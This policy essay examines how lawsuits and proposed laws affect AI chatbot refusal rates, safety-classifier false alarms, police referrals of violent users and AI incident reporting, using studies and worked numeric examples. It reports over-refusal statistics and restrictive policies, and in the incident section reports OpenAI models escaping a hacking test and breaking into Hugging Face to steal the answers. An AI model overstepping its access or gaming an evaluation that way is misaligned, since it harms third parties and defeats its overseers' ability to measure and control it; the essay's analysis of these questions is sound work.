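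Researchers have to repeat the same test to find out whether a company has become stricter. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked several models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 subjects. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the passages. GPT-5 refused less than its predecessor GPT-4.1 on almost every subject, as OpenAI had said it would.

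In early September 2025, GPT-5 began to refuse text about abortion pills, just as Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who distributes the pills by post. OpenAI doesn't distribute pills, so the bill posed little obvious risk to the company, but a cautious company might still have reacted. A month earlier, GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse far more text about Israel. Dai and colleagues tentatively link that increase to the war in Gaza rather than to any law, which suggests that refusals can jump without a legal cause. They treat both changes as leads for further investigation.

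### False alarms from deployed classifiers

These tests use requests that researchers selected, so they can't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes rules about permitted and forbidden content, has a model generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them.

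Anthropic's first classifier prototype refused too many harmless requests. The version it described in early 2025 added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of real traffic and cut the success rate of synthetic attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Its January 2026 successor refuses 0.05% of real traffic. It screens every exchange with a classifier that uses the model's internal activity and needs little compute, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

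If nearly all traffic is harmless, mistaken refusals fell from about 3,800 to about 500 per million requests. Chemists and virologists presumably receive a large share of those 500.

| Measurement | Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, 2025 | Reproduce Wikipedia text on social issues | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Pattison and colleagues, 2026 | Help to evade an indefensible rule | 75.4% |
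| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Real traffic | 0.38 points more than without them |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | Real traffic | 0.05% |

The rates differ more than a thousandfold, mostly because the requests differ. A claim that a chatbot "refuses 2% of harmless requests" therefore means little without a description of the requests.

Anthropic deployed the first classifiers in May 2025 under its own safety policy, before California's incident law took effect. They are evidence that a company can reduce false alarms, but they provide little evidence of how liability affects a company.

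### The Tumbler Ridge account

The Tumbler Ridge attacker had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. After OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account instead, because the case did not meet its standard for a referral.

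The attacker also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. O'Leary (2026) acknowledged in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* that the company found it only after her name became public. A ban may therefore stop a company from seeing what a dangerous person writes without making that person less dangerous.

The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and then herself in February 2026, and OpenAI told the police about her messages only after the attack. According to Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, Canada's AI minister demanded details of the company's safety protocols, and the justice minister threatened to legislate if he didn't like them. The ministers also asked OpenAI to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. OpenAI promised to do so and told them about its looser standard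 for referral.

OpenAI had begun to revise that standard earlier. In her letter, written the same month as the shooting, O'Leary said the company had consulted mental health and police experts "several months ago". She did not say exactly when OpenAI loosened the standard. The Raine family's lawsuit, filed in August 2025, may have prompted the review, but so may the argument among staff in June.

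Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about failures to report violent users, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). Staff who fear missing another attacker can push a company to refer more users to law enforcement, even if no court does.

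At this point, almost all the pressure on companies concerned cases they had missed. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that people give privacy less weight after an attack like this one. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who advises the Canadian government, worried that companies might share intimate conversations at the slightest suspicion. She supports regulating chatbots but wants any law to define the threshold for disclosure very narrowly.

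### OpenAI's other restrictions

OpenAI had already been through one strict phase, over mental health. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive". He admitted, more plainly than AI companies usually do, that this made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users with no mental health problems, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*.

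In the same post, Altman announced that new tools would let OpenAI relax most of these restrictions. At the time, Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). OpenAI was promising looser rules while the legal pressure on it grew. A company that cared only about lawsuits wouldn't do that. ChatGPT also has to compete for users, and refusing their requests too often is bad for business.

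OpenAI became stricter with teenagers. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens while facing "a string of lawsuits" over harm to young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The company uses behaviour and other signals to predict whether a user is under 18, and moves users it thinks are under 18 to the teen version. Adults it misjudges can confirm their age through Persona, a verification company, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

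Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would treat doubtful cases as under 18, which deliberately favours false alarms. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the system's error rate. Even a fairly low rate would affect many adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly identifies 90 of them but misclassifies 5% of the 900 adults. It would then put 45 adults in the teen version, where they would make up a third of the users. Those adults can correct the mistake only by proving their age to another company, and teenagers misclassified as adults have no reason to correct theirs.

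On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further limits, some of which are bound to cause over-refusal. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even if the details are available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained the weapons. These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so a historian will get the same answer as somebody who admires the killer. Both can probably find the facts in a newspaper, which makes the refusal less harmful to the historian but also less effective at keeping the facts from the admirer.

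ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the model will be more cautious with information that could be misused if recent chats contain warning signs. Teenagers will lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems even if they show no sign of violent intent.

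A stricter policy doesn't guarantee that the classifier catches more. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested over 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections had weakened. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for tighter rules on children's technology, but others can easily check whether alerts are missing. OpenAI may have set a high threshold for alerts to avoid frightening parents needlessly, or the system may have failed.

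### Known referrals to the police

OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, the largest known total for any AI company. Besides the Brazilian farmer's case, it cited one of cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, so a report may pass through several agencies before anyone acts on it.

Without an earlier figure from OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell how many more reports to the authorities the looser standard produced. Governments sent the company 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. As a rough comparison, OpenAI now contacts the authorities about possible violence about 14 times as often as they contact it in an emergency.

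Anthropic's best-known referral led to an arrest in autumn 2026. A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious offence in Florida. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a diary. She had also mentioned getting a new gun (Slashdot, *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement*, 2026), which makes the referral easier to defend.

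At least six referrals have been based on chats, more than the two that Brinsa counted. One is the Florida case. The other five involved threats made in conversations with Claude or Anthropic's customer support service, and were among at least nine reports that Anthropic made to the San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its own staff and offices. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes these threats from police records that the San Francisco Standard examined.

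Anthropic gave police the users' names or contact details in all five cases, even when its own security staff doubted the threat. One user wrote that he was taking 20 pounds of explosives to the company's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported him the next day, although its analyst didn't find the threat credible and the offices were closed that week. Another user, who later said he had been joking, wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". The employee who dealt with the police wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted a record of the incident.

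A third user, angry about a refund, threatened to bring a pistol to the office. He lived in Oklahoma, where Anthropic has no office, but a background check found a history of violence, and the security employee believed him. The man later said Anthropic had done the right thing.

Some of these reports look defensive, since Anthropic made them without believing the threats. But the threats were against its own employees, whom it has good reasons to protect whatever the law on chatbots requires. The reports therefore can't show that it would report equally weak threats against strangers.

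### Was legal pressure the cause?

No American or Canadian law requires AI companies to report violent users, so fines for failing to report can't explain OpenAI's looser standard, but lawsuits and the threat of new laws might. In February 2026 a California court combined mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and the families' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the company to notify if they might need support. OpenAI would say it acted out of concern for its users, and it could easily have been responding to legal pressure as well.

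Opponents of new laws expect a stronger reaction. The Senate Judiciary Committee has unanimously approved the GUARD Act. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as predicting that companies facing the Act's fines will "restrict access, limit features, or block minors entirely". OpenAI has already limited features for teenagers without the Act, though it hasn't blocked them. The prediction is plausible, but nobody can check it yet because the Act hasn't taken effect.

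Better classifiers make the effect of the law harder to see. Suppose a company's classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 495 harmless ones. The company then builds a better classifier and, because of lawsuits, also lowers the threshold for flagging a message. Any change in those numbers would reflect both the new classifier and the lower threshold.

| | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
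|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 90 | 495 |
| Better classifier, same catch rate | 90 | 200 |
| Better classifier, lower threshold | 96 | 400 |

With the better classifier, the company could have had only 200 false alarms, but legal pressure doubled that to 400. An outsider would see false alarms fall from 495 to 400 and might conclude that the company had become more lenient. The decline in Anthropic's false alarms and GPT-5's lower refusal rate could hide a similar shift toward strictness.

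OpenAI reports that giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context helped it judge worrying messages. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. That is encouraging, but everyday chats are a poor test for over-refusal, because the people most likely to be refused unnecessarily are those who write or ask about violence.

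The state companion-chatbot laws that take effect in 2027 offer a way to isolate the law's effect. Researchers could send the same harmless messages about suicide from accounts in a state whose law is about to start and from accounts in a state without one. They would repeat this after the law starts and compare the changes:

effect of the law = change in refusals where the law starts − change in refusals elsewhere.

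If refusals rose from 2% to 5% in the state with the law and from 2% to 4% in the state without it, the law would account for one percentage point of the increase. National publicity and new model versions would affect both states, so subtracting one increase from the other would remove their effects.

Comparing states fails if a company applies one policy to the whole country, because the difference between states will be zero however much the law changed that policy. Researchers could partly deal with this by comparing subjects instead. A law on suicide should affect refusals about suicide more than refusals about explosives, whereas a general fear of bad publicity should affect both.

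Neither comparison would separate the effect of the new threshold from the effect of the new classifier. To do that, a company would have to run its old and new classifiers at both thresholds on the same set of human-labeled past conversations. OpenAI could do this internally and publish the false positive and false negative rates for each of the four combinations without revealing any user's messages.

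### Breaking off crisis conversations

Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbots to break off the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or violent intentions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If the rate is the same in Canada, 1,500 of every million weekly users there have such conversations.

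Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly interrupt 1,350 people and needlessly interrupt about 9,985, so 12% of its interruptions would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% instead, needless interruptions would fall to about 1,000, and 57% of its interruptions would be correct. There would probably be more interruptions in both cases, because the bill also covers suicidal thoughts without a plan and threats to other people.

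A needless interruption is worse for the user than a needless hotline notice. For example, a novelist can't continue a scene with a chatbot that has stopped answering.

Even a correct flag can lead to an unhelpful interruption. Somebody might mention suicidal thoughts while asking for help with a letter to a doctor, and the chatbot would have to stop before the letter was finished. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT failed to direct people to a crisis line or similar service 9% of the time. At that rate, at most 135 of the 1,500 people would get a referral only because of the duty. The duty would also cut off many of the other 1,365, who would have got a referral anyway. Some of them might call the crisis line only because the chatbot had stopped. Others might learn not to mention suicide, which would make it harder for the classifier to recognise that they needed help.

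## Would a duty to report violent threats find dangerous users?

A legal duty to report violent threats would probably lead AI companies to refer a few more dangerous users to the police, along with a far larger number of harmless ones. Therapists in many American states, health workers in New York and schools in Britain already work under similar duties, but there is little good evidence that any of these duties has prevented violence.

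### Therapists and the duty to warn

In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him detained, but he was released, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents* that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or telling the police.

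Most other states adopted some version of the rule. Many require the warning, while ten states and the District of Columbia allow a therapist to break confidentiality but don't require it. Where the warning is required, the duty usually covers a narrow set of threats. Arizona's applies only when a patient makes an explicit threat of imminent serious harm against an identifiable victim and seems willing and able to carry it out. OpenAI used a similarly narrow standard when it decided not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account.

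The economist Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, used the differences between states to estimate the effect of these laws on homicide. In simplified form, his model is

log of homicide rate = a × mandatory duty + b × discretionary duty + state effect + year effect + controls,

where each duty counts as 1 in the years when a state has it and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between violent and peaceful states, and the year effect removes national trends. The controls include unemployment, police spending, beer taxes and other crimes, and each state can also follow its own trend. The number a then shows how much a state's homicide rate changed after a mandatory duty began, compared with what the model would otherwise predict.

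Edwards found that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5% between 1981 and 2003. In the published version, Edwards (2014), the increase is 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people.

A duty to report violent threats could lead to more deaths if it stops dangerous people from getting treatment. Therapists have good reason to tell patients about the duty in advance, and a patient who knows about it may hide his violent thoughts or avoid treatment. A therapist who fears a lawsuit may also refuse to treat him. In a survey by Rosenhan and colleagues (1993), which Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards concedes that therapists may have exaggerated because they wanted to be rid of a ruling that exposed them to lawsuits.

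Some of his checks support the result. Homicide rates did not rise in the years just before a state adopted the duty, as they might have if legislators were reacting to a crime wave. The duties had no consistent link with car theft, larceny or robbery. The effect on homicide was larger when he left out murders by strangers, which makes sense because a patient usually knows the person he threatens.

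Even so, an effect of 5% is surprisingly large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the share is similar in the United States, homicides by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. He points out that the relevant group is larger because it also includes people the law kept out of treatment. But only a minority of patients make a threat that triggers the duty.

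Homicide also rose and fell sharply during these years for other reasons, including crack cocaine. Good state figures on crack use don't exist, so Edwards relied on drug arrests and drug deaths. If crack affected states with a mandatory duty more than others, his estimate of the law's effect could include some of crack's effect. His data begin after California's duty did, so they can't show how homicide changed there when the duty took effect. He also had no data on what patients told their therapists or whether they left treatment, so his explanation is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

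Edwards found no significant effect for laws that only permit a warning, but his estimate was too imprecise to show that they work any better than laws that require one. American AI companies currently have something like this permission under the Stored Communications Act.

### New York's list of dangerous patients

After the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, New York passed a gun law called the SAFE Act. It requires doctors, psychologists, nurses and clinical social workers to report patients who are likely to seriously harm themselves or others. If county officials agree, the patient goes on a list of people who may not have guns and loses any handgun permit.

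Less than two years after the law passed, the list included about 34,500 people, fewer than 300 of whom had handgun permits, according to NBC New York. Fox News' *New York flags 278 gun owners as mentally unstable* reported slightly different figures, with 278 permit holders among 38,718 names, or about one in 139. Officials did not know how many guns the police had taken.

For nearly everybody on the list, the state had no gun permit to revoke. These figures don't show that more than 99% of the reports were false alarms, because a patient without a permit can be dangerous, and the list may stop him from getting a gun later. But the law's main remedy worked only if the patient had a gun, and the professionals judging whether he was dangerous usually didn't know whether he had one. Police who receive a report of a chatbot user's threat may similarly be able to do little except talk to him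 if he has committed no crime and owns no weapon.

According to Broome County, the SAFE Act does not require professionals to report a patient if they reasonably judge that doing so would endanger them or increase the danger to a potential victim. An AI company would find this exception harder to use because it rarely knows who else is in the user's home.

### Britain's Prevent programme

Prevent is a British government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. Since 2015, schools, hospitals, councils, prisons and other public bodies have had a legal duty to consider the need to keep people from being drawn into terrorism. A teacher worried about a pupil can refer him to the police. Specialist officers screen the referral and may pass it to a local panel called Channel, which can offer voluntary help such as mentoring or careers advice.

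The UK's anti-terror programme received a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, up 39% from the year before, and its panels took on 1,810 of them (18%) as cases, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. The previous year's share was 11%, so referrals seem to have increased in number and improved in quality.

Much of that improvement probably comes from a change in counting. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) explains that officials used to count a case once the person agreed to take part, but now count it when the panel decides to offer help. In the year to March 2025, 17% of referrals became cases under the new method, compared with 7% a year earlier under the old one. But 45% of the people whose answers officials recorded refused the help. Counting only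 those who agreed gives about 9% of referrals, the same as the average since 2015. So the quality of referrals did not obviously fall that year, even though their number rose by 27%.

Neither figure strictly measures precision. Panels take on some people just to find out whether there is anything to worry about, and officers direct most of those they screen out to other services, such as mental health care. A referral can therefore help a troubled teenager who was never going to become a terrorist. Anderson (2025), the programme's interim commissioner, writes in the review *Lessons for Prevent* that only "a tiny proportion" of people referred go on to engage in terrorism, and that they can be identified only in hindsight.

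The surge followed an attack in July 2024 in Southport, a town in north-west England, where Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, killed three girls at a dance class and tried to kill ten other people. His schools had already referred him to Prevent three times. In December 2019, when he was 13, a teacher reported that he had carried a knife and looked up school shootings online. In February 2021 his former school reported worrying social media posts. Two months later a teacher reported that he had looked up a London bombing and seemed fascinated by the IRA and the Israel-Palestine conflict.

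Officers closed all three cases without sending him to Channel. They visited him after the first referral, but judged the second and third from the referral alone. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) concluded that he should have gone to Channel. In *The Southport Inquiry*, Mahmood told Parliament as home secretary that the thresholds had been unclear and that officers had considered each referral separately instead of recognising a growing risk. They had turned him away because he had no fixed ideology.

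The teachers reported three times, as a reporting duty is supposed to make people do, so a heavier penalty for silence could not have improved on their response. Officers read the warnings but misjudged them. The case doesn't clearly show that a good report was overlooked among bad ones, because the review found that officers had mostly met their deadlines.

Even a correct decision to intervene may not prevent an attack. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the politician Sir David Amess in 2021, had been a Channel case years earlier. According to Anderson's review, he hid his beliefs from the mentor at their first meeting, and the police never followed up on the other meetings they had commissioned.

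People made many more referrals to Prevent after the Southport attack. The duty to refer dates from 2015, so publicity is a likelier cause of the increase, as it was for reports of child abuse in Victoria. The Home Office acknowledges in its *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) that the growth has put "pressure on the system". In the year to September 2025, 393 of the people referred were aged ten or under, and 18% of referrals involved somebody with autism. A referral does not create a criminal record, but the police keep the data for six years after they close the case.

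### What a duty might do to referrals

None of these older duties involves a company that reads hundreds of millions of people's conversations. An example with invented numbers shows why that scale matters. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, of whom 900 plan serious violence during a year and mention it in their chats. If the company's classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 810 dangerous users and about 900,000 harmless ones.

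Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Before the duty, they refer 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones to the police. Once the law imposes heavy fines for missing a dangerous user, the reviewers refer people on weaker evidence, including 98% of the dangerous users and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Before the duty | Under the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 729 | 794 |
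| Harmless users referred | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Dangerous users missed | 171 | 106 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 0.9% |

The duty leads the company to refer 65 more dangerous users and 81,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,250 harmless users for each dangerous one. It can't lead to referrals of the 90 dangerous users whom the classifier never flagged, unless the company also lowers the classifier's threshold.

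OpenAI actually makes about 800 referrals a year, far fewer than the 9,729 in the first column, so its classifier and reviewers must pass on far fewer harmless users than those in the example. The invented figures show how the inputs interact, but they don't predict how many referrals a real company would make.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Extra dangerous users referred | Extra harmless users referred | Harmless per dangerous |
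|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 81,000 | 1,250 |
| 9,000 users plan violence | 648 | 81,000 | 125 |
| 90 users plan violence | 6 | 81,000 | 12,500 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% | 65 | 8,100 | 125 |
| Classifier catches only 50% | 36 | 81,000 | 2,250 |
| Reviewers under the duty refer 2% of harmless users | 65 | 9,000 | 139 |

The base rate and the classifier's false-alarm rate affect the ratio most. If ten times as many users plan violence, or if the classifier makes a tenth as many false alarms, the ratio falls to 125. The share of dangerous users the classifier catches matters less because it is already high. Catching all 900 would only reduce the ratio from 1,250 to 1,125. Having more users would increase the workload but wouldn't change the ratio, provided the same share of them is dangerous.

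Nobody knows the base rate, and a company can do little to change it. The company can improve its classifier, and the law can influence the reviewers. If the reviewers respond to the duty by referring 2% of the harmless users instead of 10%, the police receive 72,000 fewer mistaken referrals and just as many correct ones. The result therefore depends heavily on how frightened the reviewers are, and a one-sided penalty changes that.

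A duty might be worthwhile even at a ratio of 1,250 to one. If the police spent two hours on each mistaken referral, the extra 81,000 would take 162,000 hours. That is a year's work for about 95 officers, spread over every country where people use the chatbot. If the duty prevented even ten murders, few people would call that time wasted, so police time alone is a weak argument against it.

The greater problem is that small changes could cancel the benefit. In the example, the duty leads the company to refer 9% more dangerous users, but the police would have to sort through about nine times as many referrals to find them. If that made officers about 8% less likely to stop each dangerous user in time, they would stop no more attacks than before. Dangerous users could also learn to keep their plans to themselves. If more than about 8% of the 900 did so, the company would refer fewer of them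 than it did without the duty.

### Who should set the standard?

Supporters of a duty object to companies deciding for themselves when to report threats. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante points out that OpenAI chose its own standard for calling the police and faced no legal consequences when that standard failed. Banks and health professionals can't do that. She expects companies that set their own thresholds to lean towards inaction. Her article appeared on the website of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, but gives her own opinion.

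That was probably truer of OpenAI in June 2025 than it is now, because the company has since loosened its standard. But a company can reverse a voluntary change when the news coverage stops, and its competitors don't have to follow it, while a duty would at least apply to all of them.

*Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article by law student Van Dort for a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a system modelled on the CyberTipline. Companies would report serious threats to a tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. Van Dort notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to inform the authorities when they see signs of a serious threat to life or safety. That duty could provide much better evidence than a comparison with banks, but she gives no figures on how many reports it has produced or how many were sound.

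The answer would depend largely on what triggers the duty. Van Dort suggests that the law could require companies to report content "flagged by their algorithms" as a serious threat. Read literally, that would require the company in the example to report all 900,810 flagged users to the tipline, because its own reviewers would no longer filter them. The duty to report child abuse images partly avoids this problem by requiring actual knowledge.

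### What a company can't see

The law professor Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, opposes a duty mainly because AI companies know too little about their users. Professionals who assess threats consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons as well as what the person says, and they still find threats difficult to assess. A chatbot company usually has only the conversation. Its users write crime novels, act out scenes from video games and complain about their bosses, often in violent language. Diab expects that companies under a duty would report cases they are unsure about to the police.

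He uses the Tumbler Ridge case to support this. The police had dealt with several mental health calls at the attacker's home, and doctors had hospitalised her against her will more than once. Officers had also taken guns from the house, but these were later returned to their lawful owner. OpenAI knew far less about the danger than the authorities did.

The same facts can also support a duty to report. The police had the medical history and knew about the guns, while OpenAI had the descriptions of gun violence. A referral could have brought this information together. The Southport inquiry criticised officers for this kind of failure, judging each warning on its own. A company's ignorance of the context is a good reason not to let it decide alone who is dangerous, but a weaker reason to keep its information from people who know the context.

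For most harmless users, the police would have no such context either. An officer who finds no record of a user can't tell whether he is a novelist or a first-time attacker. The officer has to either close the case based on the chat alone or visit the user. Referrals are likely to be most useful for people the police already know, but a company can't tell who those people are.

Michael Geist, another Canadian law professor, worries more about surveillance. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that a reporting duty would be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents. He wants companies to publish their standards for calling the police and the number of times they do so. If the standards prove too strict, he wants the government to develop uniform ones. Canada's Bill C-34 largely takes this approach,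 since it requires disclosure but not referrals to the police.

Publishing the standards would let outsiders criticise them before an attack instead of after one. But publication doesn't remove the pressure to report too much. A company that must publish its number of referrals may fear that a low number will look bad after the next attack.

### People who stop confiding

Diab also warns that users will change what they say, or stop talking, if they think a chatbot might report them. Some of these users would need help. A man who has frightening thoughts about hurting his wife may find it easier to tell a chatbot at night than to tell a doctor, and a good answer could persuade him to see a doctor. He may not tell anyone if he fears the chatbot will report him to the police.

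Edwards's study is the best available evidence that this could lead to deaths, but it is indirect where chatbots are concerned. Therapy can make patients less dangerous, and those who avoid it lose that benefit. Nobody has shown that talking to ChatGPT makes violent people less violent, and in some cases families allege the opposite. If chatbots don't help, driving dangerous users away from them does less harm than driving patients away from therapy, although the company loses its chance to notice those users.

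Companies already refer some users, so part of this effect may have happened without a duty. Anybody who read about the arrest of the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported has reason to be more careful. A legal duty would attract far more attention than one arrest, and it would be easy to avoid, because somebody who is seriously planning an attack can run a downloadable model on his own computer, where no company reads what he types. Someone who is merely upset is less likely to take the trouble, so the users companies can still see could be even more harmless on average than they are now.

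### The danger of a police visit

A mistaken referral can end in injury or death. Van Dort, who supports a duty to report, concedes that police can startle people when they arrive and that this can lead to violence. OpenAI has raised the same concern. The officers have been told that someone is planning to kill, so they may arrive armed and nervous. The user may be in a mental health crisis or own a gun.

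No one has measured how often police visits after chatbot referrals go wrong, but even a small risk would matter. If one in 10,000 of the extra 81,000 mistaken referrals in the example led to a death, about eight harmless people would die. The duty would then have to prevent more than eight killings by the 65 additional dangerous users to save lives overall. A phone call or a visit from a mental health worker would often be safer, and Britain's Prevent shows that a system can offer most people help without treating them as criminals. But police can't safely send a mental health worker to someone who may have a gun, and they often can't tell from the chat whether he does.

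Van Dort thinks expert screening would limit this risk. It could, if the experts reject most of the weak cases. But they may be no less cautious than a company, because they too would face blame after an attack they failed to prevent. Prevent's officers, for example, are specialists, and they now need senior approval to close a case.

### A narrow duty

*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who advises the Canadian government. She says that a company with real concerns about a threat to people's safety should tell the police even if the threat isn't imminent. But she considers a duty to report every suspicion "just not workable", because the police couldn't handle the reports and many would concern harmless behaviour. The Canadian government considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it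 after strong opposition.

Laidlaw's position is sensible but hard to turn into a rule. She expects that a legal minimum might not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. A law that required a credible and imminent threat would produce few false alarms, but by OpenAI's reading it would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, the case that created the demand for a law. A law without the word "imminent" might have covered that account, but it would also cover many people who say in anger that they will kill somebody one day. A reviewer who can be punished only for missing a threat would have little reason not to report them.

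## Will AI incident laws bring too many reports or too few?

AI incident laws are more likely to bring too few reports than too many, because a company that reports an incident admits its own failure and may then face an investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity. Fear of blame can therefore keep a company quiet about an incident. The same fear pushes it to refer a possibly violent user to the police even when it is unsure, because a referral reports somebody else's conduct. Some older self-reporting duties, however, have brought too many reports.

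### When silence is cheaper

Suppose that an incident report costs a company R, including lawyers, regulators' questions and bad publicity. If the company stays silent and outsiders find out, it pays S. With q as the probability that they find out, reporting is cheaper when

q × S > R.

California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, so a company that expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught hiding an incident would pay at most $100,000 on average. That may be less than its lawyers would charge during an investigation. Lost trust could hurt the company far more than the fine, but only if someone discovers the cover-up.

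OpenAI had little chance of keeping its best-known incident secret. In the summer of 2026, its models escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Outsiders would have been much less likely to notice a model that deceived its developers without leaving their servers.

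California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI despite its openness, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He might have done so even if the company had stayed silent, since Hugging Face had already gone public, but other developers will have noticed that openness did not prevent an investigation.

### Data breaches

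European data protection law shows that companies can also report their own failures too readily. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to tell a regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received about 3,300 reports in the year before the change and 13,840 in 2018–19.

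In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, deputy commissioner of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, complained of over-reporting. The office was getting about 500 calls a week, and about a third of the callers decided after talking to its staff that their breach did not need reporting. He said some organisations reported to protect themselves and others thought they had to report everything.

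Of the about 12,000 cases the office closed in the first year, 17.5% required the organisation to do something, and fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or a formal improvement plan. An organisation that failed to report, however, risked a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide revenue. R was small and S was large, so the formula predicts what the office saw.

By 2020–21 the number of reports had fallen to about 9,500. Organisations may have learned where the reporting threshold was, or that the regulator rarely punished failures to report.

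The same law produced very different numbers elsewhere. The law firm DLA Piper counted 40,647 breach reports in the Netherlands between May 2018 and January 2020, but only 1,886 in Italy. Per head of population, the Dutch reported about 75 times as many breaches. Dutch organisations had been under a national reporting duty since 2016, which may explain part of the gap. Many Italian organisations probably had breaches and did not report them. It will therefore be hard to predict the number of reports from an AI incident law's wording without also knowing how the regulator treats companies that report.

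### Crashes of automated vehicles

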